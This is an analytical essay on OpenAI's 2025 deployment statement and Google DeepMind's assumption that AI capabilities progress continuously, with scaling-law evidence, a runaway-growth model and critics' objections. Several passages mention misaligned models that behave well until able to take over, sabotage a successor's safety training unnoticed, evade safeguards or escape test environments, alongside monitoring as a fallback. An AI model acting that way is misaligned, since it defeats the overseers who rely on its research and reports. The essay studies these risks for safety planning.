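In the same example, a developer that delayed a model only when it was at least 95% sure of harm would make the wrong choice. It would release the model with a 5% chance of causing 400 units of harm, accepting an expected loss of 20 units to avoid losing 9 through delay. A 95% standard would make sense only if delay meant losing 380 units, nearly as much as the harm itself. The greater the possible harm is compared with the loss from waiting, the less evidence a developer should need before it waits.

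A company's own experience can mislead it about whether delaying models is worthwhile. If it delays ten models that each have an independent 5% chance of causing the harm, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them would have caused it. Most companies in this position would therefore see ten delays that seemed pointless and be tempted to abandon a policy that was worth having.

The arithmetic can also be abused, since anyone can justify a delay by imagining a large enough disaster. Jack Clark came to stress a version of this problem. In his retrospective on GPT-2, he wrote that it is hard to know when forecast risks will arrive or how severe they will be, which is a big problem for people who use them to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison 2024). Clark was mainly warning about government powers, which he thought would be almost impossible to take back. A company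 can undo a delay much more easily, by publishing the model the following week, but it can't recall a published model. People who want a delay should still have to give reasons, but they should need less evidence than people who want a permanent law.

OpenAI's statement doesn't contain the rule Brundage feared, which would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company acted at all. Parts of the statement suggest the opposite, since it says that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and that the company tries to develop safeguards for dangers that are still far from deployment.

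But these passages are about preparing safeguards, and Brundage was worried about releases. A company can start work on safeguards early and still release every model on schedule. The statement treats deployment as good for safety by default and considers restrictions for cases where the risks become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". Brundage was right that this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, but the statement doesn't specify how heavy that burden is, and it doesn't support his words "overwhelming" and "imminent".

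The choice of example still matters because GPT-2 is the only past decision that the statement presents as a case of outsized caution. OpenAI could have cited GPT-2 as an early precedent for iterative deployment, since it released a small model, looked for misuse, shared what it found, and then released the next size. That account would also have shown that the policy sometimes involves waiting.

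Brundage said that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the company wrote the statement this way and what it hoped to achieve by dismissing caution. OpenAI had dissolved its AGI readiness team, where he had worked, the year before. TechCrunch pointed to competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had recently released R1, a freely available model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several important tests. Altman had said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. Competition gave the company a reason to want faster releases, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced how OpenAI described GPT-2.

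## Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, April 2025

On 2 April 2025, about a month after OpenAI said it had come to believe that AI progress is continuous, Google DeepMind published its plan for AGI. Shah and colleagues listed continuous progress as one of the plan's five assumptions, and spent several pages on what it means and what might undermine it. The other four are that developers will keep using roughly today's methods, that AI won't stop improving at human level, that nobody knows when AGI will arrive (2030 is plausible), and that AI may speed up its own development.

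The plan needs an assumption about continuity because of what Shah and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". With most technologies, people can release a product in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. If the harm could damage humanity as a whole, a developer has to act before it has clear evidence of danger. But precautions based on little evidence are more likely to be useless or to backfire.

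Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, gave an example in a later 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, where he spoke for himself and not for the company. A few years earlier, safety researchers had liked the idea of adding more writing about AI alignment to models' training data, so that the models could help with the research. Now they would mostly rather remove it, because a model might learn to imitate the malicious AIs described there, or learn how to evade its developer's safeguards. A company that had bound itself to the earlier policy would have been stuck with what now looks like a mistake.

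DeepMind proposes to prepare now for the dangers it can foresee and to put off preparing for the rest until it has more evidence. This is safe only if there is some warning before those other dangers arrive, and DeepMind relies on approximate continuity for that warning.

### What the assumption allows

DeepMind assumes that general AI capabilities rise "fairly smoothly and predictably" with the inputs, without large jumps, however fast that happens in calendar time. Its plan depends on progress being both smooth and predictable, and smooth progress isn't always predictable. If capabilities began to rise much faster, even without a jump, a developer that had extrapolated from the earlier trend would badly underestimate later capabilities.

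In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count a sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, because it would have much the same consequences, but only if capabilities accelerate relative to the inputs. Suppose each doubling of the inputs has so far added one point to a model's score, and the next four doublings add 2, 4, 8 and 16 points. The model would gain 30 points instead of the four expected from the earlier trend, so this would presumably count as a jump. Four doublings that added one point each would not count, however quickly they came.

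The plan can also cope with some sudden improvements, within three limits:

- They must not be too large. A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump.
- They must not be too frequent. A developer can mount an emergency effort to deal with an occasional surprise, but it can't afford to do this all the time.
- They must not be too general. If a model suddenly improves at one narrow skill, its other weaknesses will probably still stop it from completing real tasks.

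The limit on size reflects the kind of harm that most worries DeepMind, which requires a model to carry out complex plans reliably. On a 20-step task where any mistake means failure, a model that improved from 0% to 60% reliability per step would still succeed only about once in 27,000 attempts, while a much smaller improvement from 90% to 99% would make it fairly dependable. The size of the jump the plan can tolerate therefore depends on how reliable the model already is.

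The argument from limited generality is more convincing when an AI acts alone than when it helps a criminal. A model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be too poor at planning to attack a company by itself. But a skilled human attacker could do the planning and use the model only to find the flaws.

Shah and colleagues don't quantify any of these limits, but they explain that developers need wider safety margins when progress is less predictable, and that if progress were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would take more resources than anyone has.

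The assumption also covers only fairly gradual increases in inputs. If a developer trained its next model with 1,000 times as much computation as its last, it might see an enormous gain without contradicting the assumption. To benefit from continuity, a developer has to increase its inputs in modest steps and test its models after each step.

### What the plan takes from it

DeepMind uses the assumption to justify improving its safeguards by trial and error. Some mistaken beliefs will become apparent only in more capable models, but DeepMind expects to discover them along the way if capabilities rise gradually.

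DeepMind also treats extrapolating current trends as a way to anticipate what future models will be able to do. If its models are getting better at hacking, for example, it can improve its methods for detecting misuse before the models become dangerous. This requires knowing accurately what the models can already do, and a company can overlook abilities in its own systems. Shah and colleagues value iterative deployment because a model's many users are likely to find abilities the company has missed.

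Rohin Shah told Wiblin that the assumption also helps DeepMind decide how often to test for dangerous capabilities. DeepMind sets the alarm threshold on these tests below the level it considers dangerous, leaving a safety buffer. Suppose danger begins at 100 points, the alarm is set at 80, and a month of development usually adds 5 points. If a model scored 72 last month, its successor will probably score about 77. Even triple the usual gain would take it only to 87, so DeepMind can rely on last month's test. Shah therefore sees little benefit in requiring these tests before every release, and thinks such a rule would push staff to design tests that are quick rather than good. But if AI research sped up until a month added 30 points, the buffer would be too small.

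Shah doesn't apply this reasoning to how a model is inclined to behave. When Wiblin asked whether a new model might be far more "evil" than the last, Shah said inclinations could change a lot between models, because small changes late in training can have big effects. He thinks a developer does have to check a model's behaviour before release if the case for safety depends on that behaviour being good.

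This is a serious restriction because much of alignment concerns what models are inclined to do, and approximate continuity is an assumption only about their capabilities. Shah expects to see many of the underlying problems in advance and make progress on them. But he told Wiblin that safety methods also have to keep working when an AI first becomes able to take over, since a misaligned AI might behave well until then. He added that the success of alignment methods on current models isn't much evidence of how well those methods will handle the problems that worry him. OpenAI's argument depends more on lessons from current models carrying over to later ones.

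Finally, the assumption lets DeepMind limit how far ahead it plans. Shah and colleagues want safeguards for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", meaning the next few large increases in inputs. They do not try to safeguard arbitrarily capable systems. Shah told Wiblin that in practice he usually looks between three months and five years ahead.

The biggest risks that the plan postpones are those of superintelligence. Shah and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to have abilities that nobody has thought of yet, and the safeguards for these can't yet be designed. They also postpone the risks from an AI that edits its own parameters and from "goal drift", in which a model's goals change because of what it learns or works out while in use. In 2025 they judged that models were still far too weak at this kind of learning for goal drift to be an immediate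 concern, and recommended monitoring how well models can do it.

Shah told Wiblin that it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem with superintelligence in advance. That is a good reason not to rely on a complete plan, but it doesn't show that the missing parts will be ready in time. Shah and colleagues expect to foresee the postponed risks only if safety research accelerates along with capabilities. Continuity gives them a warning measured in computation and research effort, so how many months of warning they get depends on how fast those inputs grow.

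### How runaway growth fits the assumption

DeepMind considers it plausible that AI will automate research and set off a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and so produces still better AI. Shah and colleagues describe this loop with an economic model of research that Jones published in 1995 and Erdil and colleagues later applied to software. In the equations below, the sign ^ marks a power:

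(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort that goes into improving it, and the left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A. θ sets how productive research is overall. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is lower, some of the added effort is wasted.

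Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. More efficient software lets the same computers do more research, so I = cA. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

If γ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. This happens when λ/β is above 1, which means the extra research done by better software more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

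For example, if λ is 1, β is 0.8, and θ, *c* and the starting efficiency are all 1, then γ is 1.2 and the solution after *t* years is A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5).

The same growth looks very different when plotted against research effort. Let R be the total research done so far, where one unit is what the AI researchers would do in a year at their starting efficiency. R increases at rate A, so dividing dA/dt by A gives dA/dR = A^0.2. The solution is A = (1 + 0.8R)^1.25, a smooth curve that bends only gently upwards.

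| Year | Efficiency (A) | Total research effort (R) | Time until A next doubles | A if research effort had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 236 days | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 8 | 142 days | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 780 | 47 days | 6.0 |
| 4.5 | 100,000 | 12,499 | 24 days | 6.7 |
| 5 | no finite value | no finite value | none | 7.5 |

The last column shows what a research team of fixed size, human or AI, would have achieved. Both cases use the same formula linking efficiency to total research and differ only in how much research gets done. The fixed team does five years' worth of work in five years, while the self-improving team does 780 years' worth in the first four years and almost 12,000 more in the next six months.

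Between the start and year 4.5, the yearly gain in efficiency grows a millionfold, but the gain from each additional unit of research grows only tenfold, so there is no jump by DeepMind's definition. A developer that knew the curve and accurately counted the research its AI systems had done could have predicted every value in the table.

The outcome is very sensitive to β. If β is 1.2 instead of 0.8, λ/β falls to 0.83, and efficiency after five years is 32 instead of infinite. Erdil and colleagues estimated the same ratio for chess programs, the field with the best data. Their standard error was 0.15, so the true ratio could be slightly above 1. In several other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, their median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues therefore call hyperbolic growth plausible rather than likely.

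The feedback loop also requires AI to do the whole job of research. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that a superhuman programmer would probably not be enough, because it would speed up experiments without supplying most of the ideas. He compared such a system to the microscope, which made biologists more productive without causing runaway growth.

DeepMind's assumption fails in the same model if β is −0.5, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. Efficiency then reaches 100 when R is 1.8 and 10,000 when R is 1.98, and it grows without limit as R approaches 2. Capability explodes relative to research effort itself, which is the kind of acceleration that the footnote counts as a jump. Approximate continuity is therefore compatible with an explosion in calendar time, but it rules out one relative to research effort.

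Shah and colleagues point out two simplifications in the model. It exaggerates growth by assuming that research needs only thinking, when it also needs experiments that may use a lot of computation. It also holds the stock of computers fixed, which makes growth slower than it would be if companies kept building more. The model doesn't specify how much more an AI can do when A, the efficiency of its software, rises tenfold. The worked case shows that DeepMind's two assumptions are consistent, but it isn't evidence that real capabilities are smooth, because a smooth equation like this one can't produce a sudden break.

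### What happens to human reaction time

In the worked case, a safety team that needs 30 days to recheck its safeguards each time efficiency doubles would have far more time than it needs for the first few years. It would start to fall behind when efficiency passes roughly 30,000, about seven and a half months before year 5. If the team needed only three days, it could keep up until about 23 days before year 5. That is almost seven months longer, but efficiency would rise 100,000-fold during those months.

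In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Daniel Filan raised this problem with Albanie, a co-author who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions. Filan didn't see how people could run an experiment, think about the result and build a safeguard if capabilities were advancing very quickly in calendar time. Albanie replied that DeepMind would keep estimating how far ahead its existing safeguards would hold, reassess the risks at shorter and shorter intervals, and stop if it could no longer do the necessary checks.

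Filan then asked what would happen if the reassessments came every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and called this "a fairly foundational component" of the plan when progress is fast. Shah and colleagues write that their approach is not primarily aimed at automating safety research. Albanie said DeepMind is pursuing several approaches for now, but its plan would move towards automation if AI development accelerated.

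The arithmetic of the worked case supports this answer up to a point. Each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If AI systems did all the safety checks, and worked faster in proportion to their efficiency, each check would take half as long as the last, so the checks would get further and further ahead of the doublings. This assumes that the checks don't become harder as the systems improve. Any step that people keep for themselves also limits how fast the checks can go. If people needed two days to approve each stage, they would fall behind about two weeks before year 5.

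Rohin Shah is fairly confident that AI can speed up safety research as much as capability research. He told Wiblin that the two kinds of work are similar, so the same systems should be able to do both if a company is willing to provide the computing power. Shah and colleagues are more cautious about the longer term, and think DeepMind may have to invest more in automating safety work if AI helps capability research more. Shah worries more that governance will fall behind, because it requires different skills and he doubts that most governments will be willing to use AI to speed up their own work.

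People also have to be able to trust AI systems that do safety research. Like OpenAI in 2022, Shah and colleagues hope each aligned system will help align the next, which they call bootstrapping. DeepMind's first line of defence against misalignment is to train an aligned model, and its second is to monitor and restrict the model in case that training has failed. The monitoring may prevent a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it can't make the model do its best at research. Such a model could sabotage its successor's safety training, and people might not notice because novel research is hard to check. The plan for very fast progress therefore depends on DeepMind having already aligned the systems that do the research.

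Albanie told Filan that progress would have to stop if DeepMind couldn't be confident in its automated safety research, and he thought it highly plausible that this would become the bottleneck. But the safety researchers can't enforce a stop. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that his team only advises, and that Google's chief executive could overrule its recommendation not to release a model. Shah and colleagues also recognise that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less careful one races ahead.

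### How DeepMind's claim differs from OpenAI's

OpenAI said that it could be wrong about how progress will unfold, but didn't say what would change its mind. DeepMind's plan is more specific. Shah and colleagues write that DeepMind would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach if a new way of building AI replaced the current one. They also accept that a radically different training technique could bring a sudden improvement even within the current paradigm, though they think it unlikely. Albanie told Filan that writing the assumptions down had helped the authors work out when they would need to abandon some of them.

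The two companies also draw different conclusions from continuity. OpenAI used it to argue that releasing models makes AI safer, partly because society gets time to adapt. DeepMind's assumption doesn't guarantee that time, since it allows AI to change the world within months. DeepMind mainly uses continuity to decide which risks to work on first. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the plan to the public, didn't mention continuity, whereas OpenAI had put it near the top of its statement.

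DeepMind's assumption of continuity is partly tied to its commercial interests. Rohin Shah's case against testing for dangerous capabilities before every release relies on continuity, and a company that can skip those tests can release its models sooner. His argument is reasonable as long as capabilities rise slowly enough for the safety buffer to cover the gap between tests.

DeepMind's definition is clearer than OpenAI's, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether progress fits it. They would need to know the inputs to tell whether a gain was out of proportion to them, and developers often keep the inputs secret. Shah and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the computing power behind GPT-4. Research done by AI will be even harder to measure, because one system may achieve far more in an hour than another. If a model improved much more than expected, its developer could always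 say afterwards that AI had done more research than anyone had realised. The assumption can be tested only if developers measure that research as it happens and predict what it should produce. Albanie acknowledged to Filan that the approach relies on "very careful measurement" of how well models can do research.

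## DeepMind's evidence for the assumption and the objections to it

Shah and colleagues called the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust". They argued that large jumps have been rare in other technologies, and that scores on broad tests of AI rise predictably with computation. They found that sudden gains on single tasks are uncommon and often result from how researchers measure performance. They also thought nobody had convincingly described how a large jump could happen in future. But they admitted that no theory rules one out, so their case rests mostly on past experience.

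### Jumps in other technologies

Companies spend billions of dollars a year and employ thousands of researchers to make AI more capable. Shah and colleagues expect this to smooth out progress, because such a large effort splits into many smaller projects. If overall progress is the average of 100 equally important projects, and one suddenly goes ten times as fast as planned, the average rises by only 9%. If the projects depend on one another, the effect may be smaller still, because the slow ones hold back the rest. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves fewer big ones to discover later.

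The historical evidence comes from AI Impacts (2015), a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden progress and last updated its findings in March 2021. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Across 38 measures of technology, it found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. For example, explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best earlier explosives, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress.

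About a third of the measures had at least one jump this large and clear. AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate. It counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, with a guess that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Someone who replied thought even four might be too many.

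How much this should reassure an AI developer depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported an average of 0.001 large, clear jumps per year for each trend, or about a 1% chance over ten years. She also reported that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If a developer's next ten record-setting models each had a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one would be about 13%. The rate per data point is probably more relevant to a company that sets several records a year.

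DeepMind's paper cites a different page from 2020 for the conclusion that the base rate is low. The page is apparently *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which AI Impacts first published in February 2018. It describes the base rate as "extremely low", but relies on about five verified examples from an unfinished investigation. After the larger search was finished, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. DeepMind's wording, "relatively low", is cautious enough to be consistent with that finding.

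AI Impacts also measured jumps against calendar time, while DeepMind's assumption is about inputs. Suppose a technology gains one point each time research spending doubles, and spending doubles every ten years. If a government then increases spending a thousandfold for one project, the technology gains about ten points at once. AI Impacts would record a jump of 100 years, but by DeepMind's definition there would be no jump. Something like this may have happened with nuclear weapons, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before. Some of the historical jumps may therefore not count against DeepMind's assumption.

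The AI Impacts study is weaker evidence for DeepMind's assumption because it counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress, which is a very long time in AI. A model that advanced the field by five years in one step would not have counted, although five years is about the time between GPT-2 and OpenAI's first reasoning model. The study's two AI trends are also weak evidence. The best chess programs' ratings showed no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018, but Grace noted that the programs were once four years ahead of their trend. Image recognition showed no ten-year jump when the neural network AlexNet appeared, but that trend had only two years of earlier results.

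DeepMind's argument about many small projects also depends on jumps being rarer in measures that people put more effort into improving. Grace listed this as an open question, but her data give it some support. In the AI Impacts figures, 11 of 16 individual product features, such as the size of a ship, had at least one large jump, while none of six measures of overall performance, or how well a product did its main job, had one. General AI capability is more like overall performance, but six cases are too few to settle the question.

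Another pattern in the data is more worrying for the plan. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check. DeepMind can tolerate an occasional surprise because it expects to have time for an emergency effort. But if jumps tend to begin periods of faster progress, a second surprise may come before the developer has dealt with the first.

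### Predicting scores on broad tests

Studies of AI models are more direct evidence, because they compare capability with at least one of the inputs. Shah and colleagues focused on broad tests, since a jump in general ability should affect many tasks at once. They cite Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of questions for language models. Owen found that extrapolating scores on these tests across a tenfold increase in training computation gave errors of up to 20 percentage points. At worst, that is a poor forecast, since a developer that expected 70% and got 90% would have a model that made only a third as many mistakes as expected.

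In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) did much better. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made their predictions in two steps. The first formula gives a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, from the computation used in training:

L = E + λC^(−η)

L is the loss, C is the computation, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The researchers estimated λ and η from small models. If η were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the removable part of the loss by about a fifth. The second formula turns the loss into an average error rate on a set of tasks, where ε, k and γ are also estimated constants:

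error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Gadre and colleagues predicted their largest model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation needed to train it. This impressive result is consistent with approximate continuity.

However, they kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which a much smaller model already scored at least ten points above chance. This excluded tasks that small models could not do at all, where a sudden gain would be most surprising. The method also works only for models trained on the same data, and the largest model had fewer than five times as many parameters as GPT-2.

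A forecast of average performance can also be accurate when the forecasts for individual tasks are not. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each missed by about five points in unrelated directions, their average would typically miss by only 1.2 points. Gadre and colleagues acknowledged that individual tasks can be hard to predict. A developer concerned with safety may care about just one task, such as breaking into computer systems, and an accurate average is little help if the forecast for that task is wrong.

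In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared the scores of 77 models from many developers on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three measures together accounted for about 97%. So a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others.

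The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer had built in a similar way. Within the families for which Ruan and colleagues could work out the computation, general ability followed a nearly straight line:

S = θ·log C + ν

S is the ability score, C is again the computation, and θ and ν differ between model families. Shah and colleagues took this as a sign that something like general competence rises smoothly, and noted that the pattern held over a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computation.

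This is probably DeepMind's best evidence, but it only covers developers making a familiar kind of model larger. A developer that finds a better way to build models moves to a new line, with a higher θ or ν, and gets more ability from the same computation. Whether that counts as a jump depends on how much research went into the discovery, which the study did not measure.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, by studying models weaker than GPT-3.5. But their method requires GPT-4's scores on simpler tests. A developer could therefore use it to estimate what a finished model can do, which is valuable for safety testing, but not to decide whether to train the model.

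### Sudden gains on single tasks

Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in small models but present in large ones. According to Shah and colleagues, Wei et al. added in 2022 that such abilities can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If abilities often emerged this unpredictably, DeepMind could not rely on trends to warn it of dangerous ones.

Shah and colleagues searched the research on emergence and found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. In one of the two they describe, GPT-3 made this jump on MAWPS, a set of math word problems, when its training computation rose more than tenfold. In the other, GPT-4 made it on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for problems on which larger models behave in unusual ways. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about ten times as much training computation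 as GPT-3.5.

In these cases, a model went from incapable to reliable in a single jump, which breaks one of the limits DeepMind sets for its plan. Shah and colleagues can reply that the tasks were narrow and that a tenfold increase in computation is not gradual. They call such large increases between models "rare though not unheard of".

Widely spaced tests can make smooth progress look sudden. This example uses Ruan and colleagues' S-shaped curve relating ability to success on harder tasks. The assumption is that each tenfold increase in computation multiplies a model's odds of success by e², or about 7.4.

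| Training computation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 3.2 | 27% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 32 | 73% |
| 100 | 88% |

A researcher who tests only the smallest and largest of the five models sees a leap of 76 points, but the scores of all five improve steadily, and the last could have been predicted from the first three. Ruan and colleagues re-examined abilities that others had called emergent and found that some followed such a curve, which they could fit using only small models. They also published their fitted curves in advance so that others could check them against later models. Shah and colleagues report the result a little too strongly, since it held for only some of the abilities.

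Shah and colleagues may also have set too high a threshold for a worrying jump. They argue that the most serious risks would surprise a developer only if performance jumped from chance to more than 90%, and that most reported jumps are no larger than 50 percentage points. That threshold makes sense for an AI that has to carry out a long plan alone without being caught. But an attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate, so a jump of less than 50 points could be enough.

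### When the scoring creates the jump

In many reported cases of emergence, researchers gave no credit for nearly right answers. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose 2023 study DeepMind cites, found that most of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench used multiple-choice questions or required an exact match. An exact match works like the 20-step task described earlier, because one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. When researchers instead counted how many characters would have to change to make an answer correct, progress looked smoother and was easier to predict.

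Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a different way. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It chooses correctly if three wrong answers get 20% each, but not if one of them gets 45%. Its score then goes from one to zero, even though the probability of the right answer is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues later identified this as one reason why test scores don't closely follow a model's loss.

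Shah and colleagues raised the main objection to this explanation themselves. People usually care whether the answer is right, and a program that is 95% correct may not run. If researchers find the smooth measure only after a sudden gain has surprised them, they could not have used it to predict the gain. Shah and colleagues said this might be "hindsight bias" and were unsure whether these results supported their assumption.

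A better approach is to give the model more attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero in ten attempts, but will succeed about ten times in 10,000. If its successor succeeds once in 100 attempts, the developer can see the ability growing long before it becomes reliable. This works only for tasks that a model can already do occasionally, and Shah and colleagues conceded that better measurement is not yet a complete solution.

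The evidence therefore answers the strong form of the first objection, that making models bigger normally causes large jumps in general ability. It doesn't show that developers can predict each dangerous ability.

### New methods applied to old models

Most studies of emergence change only a model's size. Developers also improve the models they already have, for example by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, or training it a little further. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that progress might look more sudden if researchers included these improvements, which can add a lot of capability for relatively little computation.

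They were most concerned about methods that people outside the company discover. If a new prompting technique works through an ordinary customer account, all the model's users could gain an ability that the developer never tested for safety. The developer can restrict access only after it notices the problem.

Ruan and colleagues offer some reassurance, because they could predict from weak models how much two techniques would help stronger ones. The techniques were chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and self-consistency, in which it answers several times and takes the most common result. But both techniques were already known, and the same method can't predict how much a technique will help before it has been invented.

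In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found a gap between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, that suggests how large the effect can be. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the gain came from the developer's choice, not from a trick that users discovered. Sinha and colleagues did not compare the gain with the effort behind it, so the result doesn't refute approximate continuity. But it does show why a safety margin based only on model size could be much too small.

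### Thresholds and other ways to get a jump

DeepMind also considered whether AI might be an exception to the historical pattern. It relied on work by Christiano and AI Impacts for most of the proposed reasons why it might be. AI Impacts found none of these reasons convincing but called the question open.

One proposal is that intelligence depends on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. Another proposal is that AI could create enormous value once it becomes slightly better than people. AI Impacts replied that people differ widely in skill, and that AI will overtake them at different times in different tasks.

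To answer the idea that passing some technical level could suddenly bring a huge reward, AI Impacts imagined guns that become 100 times as useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. If manufacturers know this, they will spend up to nearly 100 times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may then jump without any jump in the value a buyer gets for each dollar. By DeepMind's standard, the extra spending would also explain much of the jump in speed.

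This argument works only if people know about the threshold and are trying to reach it. No company is paying to make its models better at escaping their test environments. If a model gains that ability as a side effect of becoming a better programmer, no one will have increased spending in proportion to the danger.

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed five sources of sudden progress, including insight and recursion, by which he meant an AI improving itself. Shah and colleagues expect all five to matter, and agree that feedback loops could make progress drastically faster in calendar time. But they don't expect a jump relative to inputs, for the same reasons as before. Their argument is convincing for recursion, because an AI that improves itself adds research effort. It is less convincing for insight, because a great insight lets the same effort achieve far more. DeepMind has to assume that no single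 insight will be big enough to cause a jump across the whole field.

Shah and colleagues found threshold effects the most compelling argument against their position. For example, a model might become coherent enough in its reasoning to gain many new abilities at once. Chain-of-thought prompting has such a threshold, since it helps only models above a certain size. But Shah and colleagues pointed out that performance with the technique improves smoothly, and that the threshold is the point where it overtakes ordinary prompting. Suppose four models of increasing size score 20, 25, 30 and 35 with ordinary prompts, and 5, 20, 35 and 50 when prompted to reason first. The best available score then rises from 20 to 25, 35 and 50, so progress speeds up without a sudden leap.

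DeepMind concluded that thresholds will probably have little effect, because other technologies have them too and large jumps are still rare. The history it relies on gives some reason to doubt this, since thresholds caused several of the largest jumps. Grace explains that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane in 1903 could already fly at about the speed of the fastest ocean liners of 1909, but not far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and when they had the range in 1919, the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the record for liners.

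The same example weakens DeepMind's argument that sudden improvements in a narrow skill are fairly safe because a model's other weaknesses will hold it back. Short range held aeroplanes back for 16 years, and when that weakness disappeared, all the speed they had gained became useful at once. Similarly, a model that is excellent at finding software flaws but poor at planning might become a capable attacker after a moderate improvement in planning, without a sudden improvement in either skill.

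Grace also shows how to predict such a jump. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and a missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean without power for most of its flight. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted that the time needed to strike another continent would drop suddenly. A developer could likewise watch for the last missing skill in a dangerous combination, but only if it has already thought of that combination.

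### Objections from Mowshowitz and Filan

Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised DeepMind for stating its assumptions openly but called the assumption of continuous progress "scary as all hell". He considered the evidence from other technologies but was still not confident in the assumption. As in his reply to OpenAI, he counted several GPT models as relatively discontinuous, at least to people outside the companies, and expected more such jumps with larger effects on society.

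DeepMind's evidence partly answers this objection. Outsiders see only the models a company releases, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 probably involved about ten times as much computation. A step that large can surprise the public without contradicting DeepMind's assumption, which is about inputs. DeepMind could therefore be right even if governments and other companies had little warning.

Mowshowitz also asked how large, frequent or general a jump would have to be to break the assumption, and how heavily the plan relies on it. DeepMind sets limits on size, frequency and generality, but gives no numbers. It could base some on the studies it cites. For example, if forecasts of broad test scores have missed by up to 20 points, DeepMind could say in advance that a miss of 30 points on several tests would mean the assumption had failed. Without such numbers, people inside the company could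 reasonably disagree about whether it had failed.

He accepted that a developer should mostly plan for continuous progress, but wanted at least a rough plan in case progress suddenly stops being continuous. He described the present plan as pushing "the big red alarm button". Someone still has to decide who may push it, who must, and what happens next, and commit to those decisions early, because the company will be under great pressure to continue. DeepMind's safety team can't enforce the kind of stop that Albanie described to Filan, so this part of the objection still holds. Evidence that jumps are rare justifies keeping the emergency plan short, but a developer still needs one.

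DeepMind would also rethink its approach if the current way of building AI ended, and Filan asked Albanie what would count as that. Albanie said the assumption was quite loose. Abandoning transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, would not break it, and even evolutionary methods might fit. He said uploaded human brains and systems that hardly learn from data would not fit. A loose assumption is more likely to be true, but it also gives poor warning, because a company could change its methods radically without triggering the promised rethink.

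Filan also asked how long the assumption would hold. He suggested a crude rule: if a way of building AI has lasted 12 years, it has roughly a one in 12 chance of ending in any given year. At that rate, it has about a 35% chance of ending within five years. Albanie said DeepMind would very probably revise its plan within that time anyway. He also cited a study by the research group Epoch, which found that developers could feasibly keep increasing the inputs until 2030. The study is a better argument than the crude rule, but it only shows that the present approach can continue and doesn't rule out someone finding another.

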